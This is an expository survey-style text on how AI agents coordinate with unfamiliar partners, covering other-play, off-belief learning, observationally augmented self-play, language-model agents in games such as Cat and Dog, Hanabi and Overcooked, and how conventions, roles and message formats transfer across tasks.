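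Other-play is a training method that finds the odd lever. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. Training then maximises

the average, over all relabellings φ, of the score of agent 1 with φ(agent 2),

where φ(agent 2) is the same partner with its labels shuffled. A habit such as "pull the third lever" now succeeds only one time in nine. The odd lever stays the same under every shuffle, so pulling it always works. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better with a different method.

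Hanabi is a card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to point out cards of one colour or number, and try to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. The maximum score is 25. In one test, twelve agents from a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

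Colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each agent during training, a method called other-play. This raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. An extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 without other-play and to 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15.

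Other-play blocks only conventions that depend on labels. One Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and other-play doesn't block this convention because it works however the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler case with two levers and two rounds. Agents that match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates both policies equally. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they fail to match in the second round. Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, although *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including some that go beyond relabelling.

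### Taking a partner's actions literally

Off-belief learning blocks more of these conventions by changing how an agent interprets its partner's actions. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent as if all past actions came from a fixed policy, usually a random one, and all future actions will come from the policy it is learning. If a partner that acts at random points out a green card, the agent learns that the card is green but has no reason to think it is playable.

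Their test game, Cat and Dog, has two roles. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a wall. Alice moves first:

| Alice's action | Immediate reward | What Bob learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bail out | 1, and the game ends | Nothing |
| Remove the wall | −5 | Which animal it is |
| Turn a light on, or leave it off | 0 | Whether the light is on |

Bob then either bails out for 0.5 or guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

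Alice can use the light without a penalty, but its meaning is arbitrary. If Bob guesses its meaning at random, signalling has an expected value of (10 − 10)/2 = 0, while removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p, signalling has an expected value of 20p − 10, so Alice should signal only if p is above 3/4.

Self-play agents learned to signal the animal with the light. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, about half of the pairs scored 10 and the rest scored −10. Off-belief agents removed the wall instead and scored 5 with every partner. An off-belief Bob treats the light as random, so he would bail out for 0.5 whatever it shows. Alice therefore gets 0.5 for signalling, 1 for bailing out herself and 5 for removing the wall. If she expected Bob's future actions to be random too, bailing out would look best, because a random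 Bob wouldn't act on what he saw.

Designers can repeat the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level 1 agent, which gives useful hints, and higher levels continue in the same way. In theory, all runs with the same starting policy and settings reach the same result. The table shows average Hanabi scores from 2021:

| Training method | With itself | With other runs of the method | With an agent that imitates human players |
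|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents used different networks, so their row is only roughly comparable to the others. The level 1 result shows that a team can score almost 21 without any conventions.

Off-belief learning guarantees a single result only if agents take turns. If two robots each choose a side once, at the same moment, they have no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. Designers can avoid this by training as if one robot moved first, but the order may affect the result, so they have to agree on an order of the agents, as they do for a lexicographic convention.

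### Learning a convention by watching

An agent that joins an existing group can observe the group's convention instead of avoiding conventions altogether. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a few observations of the group to self-play. The agent trains in simulation to maximise

expected reward + λ × the log-probability of the actions it observed,

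where λ sets the weight of the observations. A few observations can't show an agent what to do in every situation. But if the group already follows some equilibrium, they can be enough to show which one, and self-play can supply the rest.

In a traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid to reach their goals and lost 5 points for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. A newcomer trained with self-play and only 20 observations, two for each driver, learned which side its group drove on. Imitating those observations without self-play didn't produce a good driver.

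In a second test, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages. Imitation alone was enough for a new speaker, which only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. It failed badly for a new listener, which also has to learn how to reach each landmark, but adding self-play to imitation worked with relatively few observations.

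The third test was a stag hunt. Two agents could each collect plants worth 1 or catch a stag together for 5 each, but an agent that went for the stag alone got nothing. Ordinary learners never settled on hunting together, because hunting earns too little reward while the partner is still bad at it. Lerer and Peysakhovich created hunters by changing the rewards, then trained newcomers under the original rewards with observations of those hunters. With a moderate number of observations, the newcomers often learned to hunt. They scored higher than pairs that trained together without observations, so watching a group can also lead an agent to a better convention than it would find by itself.

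Forcing agents to copy observations exactly can create new equilibria. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one agent to play A, the other four can settle on B. This split wouldn't be stable if the first agent were free to switch to B. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest reducing λ over time to prevent this, although a constant λ worked in their tests.

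The method needs a group with a stable convention and a chance to observe it. The observations must be what *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) calls paired data, which record both an agent's situation and its action. Such data may be hard to collect from outside the group, because an onlooker can see a car turn left without knowing where the driver wants to go.

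### Language models play Cat and Dog

Language models from different companies have learned from much of the same human writing, so we might expect them to share conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this with small games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Some models played as text agents, which chose each move from a written description, and others as code agents, which wrote a program for both roles in advance. In the prompts, the researchers told the agents that their partners would be independent and asked them to aim for high cross-play scores.

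In Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro as Alice wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then decided that a light usually means a cat and turned the light on. GPT-5.2 as Bob treated the opposite meaning as natural and guessed a dog, without considering bailing out. Three other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played safely in both roles.

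The code agents came from five models: Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. In Cat and Dog, their programs averaged 9.75 in self-play and −0.51 with programs from other models. Many put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so a light meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so no light meant a cat. Strict alphabetical order also gives the second code, since "off" comes before "on". But alphabetical order depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

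Labels can help agents coordinate if they all use them in the same way. In one game with a safe option worth 8 and two equally good conventions worth 10, nearly all the code agents followed the order of the labels and averaged 9.53 across models. But in a similar game with a single best convention, following that order led to a worse one, and the average was 6.48. In a lever game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the others and another had a big red arrow on it. Choosing either lever works if both agents do it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff.

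Hayler and colleagues ran text agents on nine tasks with two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, and judged the failure rates too high on seven, where they ranged from 4 to 53 percent. The researchers considered even 4 percent too high because they expect almost no failures on such simple tasks. They paired each model only with itself, which should be easier than working with an unfamiliar agent.

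More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because its reasoning more often assumed a convention that its partner didn't share. Newer models improved with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74 percent of the time at high effort, and Grok 4.5 went from 26 to 49 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 11 percent, while the older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time.

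Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural code could then use the light safely and earn 10. GPT-5.2 acted as if it shared a code with its copy, removing the wall only about 5 percent of the time. But it had no such code, since it otherwise turned the light on for both animals.

Copies of a model can agree without negotiating in other settings. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026), agents on a grid exchanged rankings of their preferred goals. When several wanted the same goal, each separately named the agent that should get it. With five of the seven models, the agents all named the same one at the first attempt in more than 90 percent of conflicts. The teams also finished sooner than under a fixed rule that the agent with the lowest number always wins.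 The results probably differ from those in Cat and Dog because the rankings give agents a reason to favour one answer, while neither meaning of the light is better than the other.

### A shared text of principles

As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose a "coordination-friendly definition", a short text that independent developers agree to put in their agents' prompts. Their hand-written version rules out any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and gives two tests for this. The first is whether a different, equivalent signalling code could replace the one the agent has in mind. The second is whether the players could swap roles, if they are interchangeable. The tests put the idea behind other-play into words, without requiring anyone to list the symmetries.

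With this text, both text agents always removed the wall in Cat and Dog. Failure rates fell in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also tested all 16 pairings of four models in Cat and Dog, playing five games per pairing. The average score was about 3.3 without help and 4.3 with worked examples from other games. With the text, every pairing scored 5. The sample is small, and the game suits the text particularly well.

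The text lowered performance where agents needed a convention. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, agents can work out a code in the early rounds and then use it. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 without the text and exactly 50 with it, because with the text Grok paid to reveal the answer in every round. Another game has a bridge that collapses if both agents stay on it. The text eliminated Grok's collapses, each of which carried a 1,000-point penalty, but Grok's failure rate rose from 14 to 30 percent because each agent waited for the other to go first.

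Code agents benefited less. Their average cross-play score in Cat and Dog rose from −0.51 to 4.46, but the gap between self-play and cross-play narrowed in only one other game. An automatic search produced a shorter text, with the advice to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations. This text worked better than the hand-written one when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, but neither version improved text agents' scores in a small form of Hanabi.

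### Stronger models

Most of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model was told to aim for success with unknown partners and had up to two hours to write a program, run it against itself and revise it. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners must form a convention during play, ordinary self-play agents scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with others. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172, respectively.

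Besides using different models, the earlier study had code agents write their programs in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that revision seemed essential for consistently good cross-play. The goal mattered too. When they asked for the highest self-play score instead, more capable models had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability therefore helps agents work with strangers when that is their goal, but otherwise makes them better at exploiting private habits.

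### Does the text replace agreement or move it?

In Cat and Dog, an agent gains from the text even if its partner has never seen it. If Alice removes the wall, any Bob that can name the animal in front of it will earn the team 5. Reading the text reminds Alice of this safe option, which needs no agreement beyond the rules of the game. At the bridge, one agent has to go first and nothing distinguishes the two, so a ban on arbitrary roles leaves them stuck unless they toss coins until the results differ or the text also includes a rule for choosing who goes first. Such a rule is a convention, and both designers have to adopt the same one.

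Principled methods of preparing agents for unfamiliar partners also work best when the partner's designer chose the same method. In the 2021 Hanabi tests, agents trained with level 4 off-belief learning, one such method, averaged 23.76 points with each other but only 14.46 with an agent trained with other-play, another.

Chirra and colleagues tested what happens when the shared text contains actual conventions. They gave their agents the basic rules of H-group, a set of Hanabi conventions that human players use, and paired them with two kinds of outside partner:

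| Agent | With other runs of the method | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows H-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group rules given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by Fable's H-group program | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The rules raised Claude Fable 5.1's score by more than five points with the bot that follows them, but did not raise it with the bots trained on human games. The more closely the partner follows the rules, the more useful they are. The network in the last row trained in self-play with a bonus for matching the program's actions, which is Lerer and Peysakhovich's method with a program in place of observations. The network did better than the program with every kind of partner.

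So a shared text mostly replaces agreement on specific conventions with agreement on the text itself. That can still save a lot of work, since developers can agree on one text before they know which tasks their agents will face, while conventions such as H-group apply to only one game. But general principles may not be enough for a hard task. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the model Gemma-4-31B-it scored 0.7 percent on coordination when it received the full rules of the game, and 8.8 percent when it also received coordination rules and cues about specific targets during play.

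Some of the agreement may come from the models' training text. GPT-6 Astra probably hadn't memorised solutions to the six standard Overcooked V2 layouts, since it couldn't name any of them, and the newer models' programs also worked together on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues had just designed. But models that learned from similar text may still share ideas about which actions are natural, and the experiments don't separate this from skill at reasoning about strangers. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean when they work with someone new.

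## Why is the design called task-specific, and how much carries over?

The H-group rules are useful only in Hanabi, but the lexicographic convention doesn't refer to any particular game. Boutilier called such conventions domain-independent, and Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter (2010), in *Multi-agent reinforcement learning*, wrote that conventions, roles and communication "can be used for any type of task". Even so, designers tend to start afresh for each task. Stone and Veloso wrote formations for soccer, and Tambe's pilots relied on message costs chosen for their missions. Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, added Hanabi conventions to the actions agents can choose.

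The opposing view appears in a later survey, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which describes the properties of conventions and roles as "largely considered task-specific". It doesn't name anyone who holds this view. The same passage cites Buşoniu for what conventions and roles are, but not for this claim.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Buşoniu and colleagues sort tasks into three types, according to whether the agents' goals are identical, opposed or partly shared. A designer can use conventions in all three types and still have to write a new one for every task. They add that roles and conventions remove all ties only "if properly designed".

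A convention helps little when two agents have directly opposed goals, because each agent can play the strategy with the best worst-case result. If several strategies tie, the agent can pick any of them, since each guarantees that result whatever the opponent does.

### General procedures, particular inputs

Each mechanism combines a procedure that works almost anywhere with inputs that come from the task:

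| Mechanism | General procedure | What the task has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Sort the best joint actions and take the first | Which joint actions are best, and what to put in order |
| Role | Give each role to the agent with the highest potential | The roles, their order, what they forbid and the potentials |
| Communication | Choose in turn and announce each choice | Which other facts are worth sending, and what a message costs |

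Boutilier's proof applies to any task in which the agents know the best joint actions. At the obstacle, they can find these by comparing nine numbers. In Hanabi, they would have to compare whole strategies, including what every possible hint would mean, which is most of what makes the game difficult. The sorting rule is general partly because it doesn't have to find the best joint actions itself.

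The designer also has to decide what the convention should rank, which varies across the three test environments in *ConventionPlay* (2026). In one, two agents have to choose matching actions over 20 rounds. In another, they have to meet at one of six landmarks and get no reward until they have committed to one. The third models a factory in which two agents build an object by switching between tools.

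A rule such as "left before right" solves the matching game but works poorly for the landmarks, because agents on opposite sides of a landmark have to move in different directions to meet there. Ranking the six landmarks makes more sense. Each environment also has a version in which every convention has a different payoff. Agents that know those payoffs can choose the best convention, so they don't need an arbitrary order.

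The role assignment algorithm will accept any potentials, including bad ones. Suppose a designer reuses the soccer formula exp(−0.1 × distance²) in a warehouse. Robot A is 2 metres from a shelf but on the other side of a wall, so it would have to drive 30 metres to reach it. Robot B is 8 metres away in the right aisle. The formula gives A a potential of 0.67 and B one of about 0.002, so A gets the job. The algorithm has worked correctly, but the formula uses straight-line distance, which is a good measure only on an open field.

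Agents that can communicate can announce their choices in turn in any task where they can find a good joint action. Deciding which other facts to send is harder to generalise, because a fact is worth sending only if it would change what a teammate does. A soccer robot might report its distance from the ball, while a warehouse robot might report a blocked aisle. Tambe's inequality is as general as announcing choices in turn, but someone who understands the task has to supply the costs.

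### Two robots at a narrow door

Some of this dependence is unavoidable, as a small example shows. Two identical robots face each other across a door that only one can pass through at a time. They earn 10 if one goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait and −10 if both go. The two best joint actions differ only in which robot goes first.

The designer could give both robots the rule "robot 1 goes first, and any other robot waits". This works only if exactly one of the two is numbered 1. If robots 7 and 12 meet at the door, both wait. If two manufacturers have each numbered a robot 1, both go and collide. The rule "the lower number goes first" would work for robots 7 and 12 but not for two robots numbered 1, and each robot would have to know the other's number.

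Now suppose the rule doesn't use names. Both robots see a door with another robot behind it. Like agents that share one network, they therefore take the same action unless their program makes random choices. If both wait, their memories still match at the next step, so they do the same thing again, and this continues forever. A communication channel alone doesn't help, because both robots send the same message at the same moment.

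The argument applies to any task that stays the same when its labels are shuffled. Swapping the two robots turns one of the best joint actions into the other and changes nothing else. A rule that doesn't use names has to treat both joint actions alike, so it can't select just one. The same is true of labels for actions, such as those of the nine equal levers that other-play avoids.

One way out is to use chance. If each robot goes with probability p, the expected reward is

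20p(1 − p) − 10p² = 20p − 30p²,

which is highest when p is 1/3. Even then it is only about 3.3, compared with 10 for robots that follow a shared rule. The robots do better if they settle the matter before they move. Each can draw a random number from 1 to 100 and announce it, and the one with the higher number goes. They tie once in a hundred attempts and can then draw again. This works at any door and for robots with any names, but both designers have to adopt the rule that the higher number goes first.

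The other option is to use a difference that already exists in the surroundings. The robot leaving the room could go first, for example. This rule still works if the robots are renamed, but it applies only at doors. If the robots meet halfway along a narrow corridor, neither is leaving a room, and the designer needs a different rule. So a convention that doesn't rely on names often has to rely more on the task, which helps explain why designers keep writing new ones.

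Agents can also create a difference through their own experience. Buşoniu and colleagues describe distributed Q-learning, which doesn't require an order of agents or actions. Each agent keeps a value for each of its own actions, starting at 0, and changes a value only when a new result would raise it. It changes its preferred action only when its highest value goes up.

At the door, we can add 10 to every reward so that none is negative. The robots try actions at random until, for the first time, one goes and the other waits. Both then receive a reward of 20, the highest so far, so each adopts the action it just took. If they later swap actions, they earn 20 again, but neither changes its preference because the reward isn't higher than before.

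The agents are guaranteed to eventually reach an optimal joint policy, but only if results involve no chance and rewards are never negative. In a noisy task, one lucky result could stay on record permanently. The learning procedure carries over to other tasks that meet both conditions, but what the agents learned with one partner may not carry over to another, as in cross-play.

### Keeping a convention when the task changes

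An article from the Stanford AI Lab uses basketball to distinguish task-specific skills from partner-specific ones. Dribbling and shooting are task-specific because they are useful with any teammate. Knowing when a particular teammate wants the ball is partner-specific. On this account, a convention belongs to the partners, so it might carry over to a new task if the partners stay the same.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, first tested this on people. They put 23 pairs in separate rooms and had each person choose among four options in three situations. A pair scored a point if both picked the same good option. Partners saw each other's choices after every try but couldn't communicate otherwise. After five tries, each pair moved on to a second task with three new situations.

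One situation in each task had a single good option, and nearly every pair got it right immediately. The other two had a pair of equally good options. In one of them, the same two options were good in both tasks. In the other, two different options became good in the second task. The individual results give these counts for the first try:

| The two good options | Pairs that matched in the first task | Pairs that matched in the second task |
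|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 |
| Changed | 9 of 23 | 11 of 23 |

Almost every pair kept its convention when the options stayed the same. When the options changed, the pairs did about as well as they would have by choosing at random, even though they had just practised together.

The results also suggest that people carried over a particular choice rather than a rule for choosing. Sixteen pairs ended the first task on the lower-numbered option in both situations with a tie, exactly as a lexicographic convention of taking the lower number would require. That convention would have led all sixteen to match on option 1 when options 1 and 2 became the good ones. Instead, both people chose option 1 in only three pairs and option 2 in four, and the other nine pairs failed to match. Each option had a precedent, since option 1 had been the right answer in one earlier situation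 and these pairs had chosen option 2 in another.

Shih and colleagues then built agents with separate networks for the two kinds of skill. A task module learns what is sensible whoever the partner is, and there is a partner module for each partner. The agent combines them by multiplication:

probability of an action with partner i ∝ task module's probability × partner module i's probability.

Suppose options 2 and 4 are equally good and half of the partners use each. Training pushes the task module toward the average of the agent's best replies to all its partners, so the module assigns probability 0.5 to each of these options and 0 to the others. If one partner's module assigns probability 0.8 to option 2 and 0.1 to option 4, the agent chooses option 2 about 89 percent of the time. If only one option is good, the task module assigns nearly all the probability to that option, and a new partner's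 module has almost nothing to learn.

For a new task, the researchers kept the partner modules fixed and retrained the task module with half of the old partners. They then tested the agent with the other half, with whom it had never played the new task. One new task was a larger version of the choice game. The other was a new version of a game in which one player sees a target pattern and places a red block, and the partner has to infer from this move where to put a blue block. A partner might, for instance, always place blue at the top right when red starts at the top left. The new version changed the red block's target but not the blue block's. In both tasks, these agents did better than agents with a similar modular network that wasn't trained toward the average reply.

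This is real transfer, but under favourable conditions. Both tasks had the same states and actions, and the actions had the same effects. Only the rewards changed, and only where no convention was involved. The researchers also programmed the partners to keep their conventions. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can use a convention that persists, and the human study is the better evidence that conventions do persist. The agents also played a small version of Hanabi, but only with new partners. Shih and colleagues found no straightforward way to alter that game while keeping its equally good options the same.

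### Reusing roles in larger teams and other tasks

A change in team size causes a different problem, because a table of Q-values that three agents have learned for their joint actions has no entries for a fourth agent. Proper and Tadepalli (2009), in *Multiagent Transfer Learning via Assignment-Based Decomposition*, dealt with this in real-time strategy games by splitting coordination into two levels. The upper level assigns agents to tasks, and the lower level decides how they carry them out. This let them transfer what agents had learned in one part of a game to other parts, including from parts with few agents to parts with many.

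The split helps because the agents can reuse what they learn. If they have learned how valuable it is for one archer to attack one tower, given the distance and the archer's health, they can use the same values for every archer and tower in a larger battle. They only have to work out the assignment again, though this gets harder with more archers and towers. Three archers can divide themselves between two towers in 8 ways, while ten archers can split among five towers in 9,765,625 ways.

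The values also have to mean the same thing in the larger battle. If a tower falls only when four archers attack together, the value of a single archer's attack is a poor guide to what a group can do. The battle also has to contain the same kinds of unit, since agents can't use values learned for archers to decide what to do with a ship.

In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) tried to cover tasks with much less in common by creating a standard way to specify roles and goals for learning agents. A role lists the actions an agent may take, given what it has seen and done so far. The designer also sets how strictly the role applies, from 0 for a suggestion to 1 for a ban on all other actions. A goal is a bonus the agent receives when its history contains a certain sequence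 of events.

They used the same software in four simulated environments, with a learning algorithm for each that had done well there without roles. In three of the environments, they also tested a version with roles but no explicit goals. The table shows the total rewards:

| Environment | No roles or goals | Roles only | Roles and goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators chasing prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
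| Cooking in a shared kitchen | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Managing a warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |
| Defending a computer network | 162.4 | not tested | 188.9 |

Roles and goals together raised rewards by 12 to 23 percent. Roles alone raised them by 8 percent at most and made almost no difference in the kitchen. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from telling agents about useful intermediate steps rather than from dividing the work. If the totals include the bonuses for reaching goals, the real improvement is smaller.

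The notation and the software carried over between environments, but Soulé and colleagues wrote the roles by hand for each one, such as chef, assistant and server for the kitchen, and transporter and inventory manager for the warehouse. They acknowledge a possible bias, because they designed these specifications to cover everything the agents might observe. The agents therefore never faced a situation that their roles didn't cover. The researchers also expect difficulties in environments where suitable roles change over time.

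The roles themselves can in principle be transferred. Soulé and colleagues cite a 2008 method by Wilson and colleagues that moves learned roles from one environment to another, but consider those roles too closely tied to particular tasks. Hong found that even within a single task, agents may not coordinate as a role's name suggests, so reusing the name is not enough to transfer the role.

### One way of sending messages for several tasks

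A learned message format usually depends on the size of the team and on what its agents can observe. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed one that agents can use in several tasks at once. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent's observation becomes a list of objects, such as teammates and enemies, with the same number of features for each.
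2. A shared network compresses this list, however long it is, into a message of ten numbers.
3. For every sender and receiver, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 for how important the message is. Only messages with scores above a threshold get through.
4. Another network combines the messages that arrive into a summary of fixed length, which helps the receiver decide which objects to focus on.

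During training, another network predicts each sender's action from the messages. This encourages agents to send messages that reflect what they are about to do.

Zhu and colleagues trained agents on five series of related tasks, learning all the tasks in a series together. In two of the series, agents collect objects in a grid world, where one can pick up a diamond only while another stands on a button of the same colour. Two more consist of StarCraft battles, and the last consists of short football scenarios. The table compares the average percentage of wins with those of two other methods that also learn several tasks together but don't send messages:

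| Series | Shared message format | DT2GS, no messages | RIT, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents collecting objects | 98 | 3 | 99 |
| Three agents collecting objects | 98 | 47 | 83 |
| StarCraft, Marines only | 68 | 69 | 21 |
| StarCraft, Stalkers and Zealots | 91 | 34 | 41 |
| Football | 78 | 67 | 4 |

The new method was best in three series and about level with the best alternative in the other two. The methods differ in more than their use of messages, so the table doesn't show how much the messages contributed.

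The Marine battles are the clearest test of team size because they all use the same kind of unit. The method won 99 percent of battles with three Marines against three, 40 percent with five against six, 68 percent with eight against nine and 67 percent with ten against eleven. DT2GS, whose agents don't communicate, won more often in the two largest battles, with 74 and 78 percent. So a single format can work for teams of 3 to 10 agents, but in this series it brought no overall advantage over agents that didn't communicate.

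Zhu and colleagues also had to adjust how important a message must be for an agent to send it, although the procedure for sending messages was the same throughout. They set this threshold to 0.5 everywhere except in the Marine battles, where they used 0.9. The higher threshold tended to help the Marines, but it reduced the win rate in football, in the battles with Stalkers and Zealots, and in the grid world with two agents.

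The researchers also had to decide how to describe the objects in each environment, using 17 features in the grid world, 16 in StarCraft and 43 in football. Agents learned a separate set of messages for each series, so nothing they learned in football had to work in StarCraft. They also never faced a task that was missing from their training. A stricter test would train them on three of the Marine battles and then try them on the fourth without further learning. The experiments also don't compare the method with a version of itself trained on one task at a time, which would show whether learning the tasks together helps.

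In all this work, the designers decided what the tasks had in common before the agents began to learn. The tasks in Shih and colleagues' work shared states and actions, and those in Zhu and colleagues' work shared a list of objects with fixed features. A mechanism built this way can be reused within a family of tasks, which is valuable if a team's size changes or a warehouse gets new shelves. But this is a much weaker result than a mechanism that works in an unfamiliar task without any design.

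Language models may instead make the design work easier. Soulé and colleagues hope to use them to write roles and goals automatically. The coding agents that played Overcooked with unfamiliar partners already do something similar when they write a program for a game. Such a program is as task-specific as one a person writes, but nobody has to work out the conventions again for the next game.
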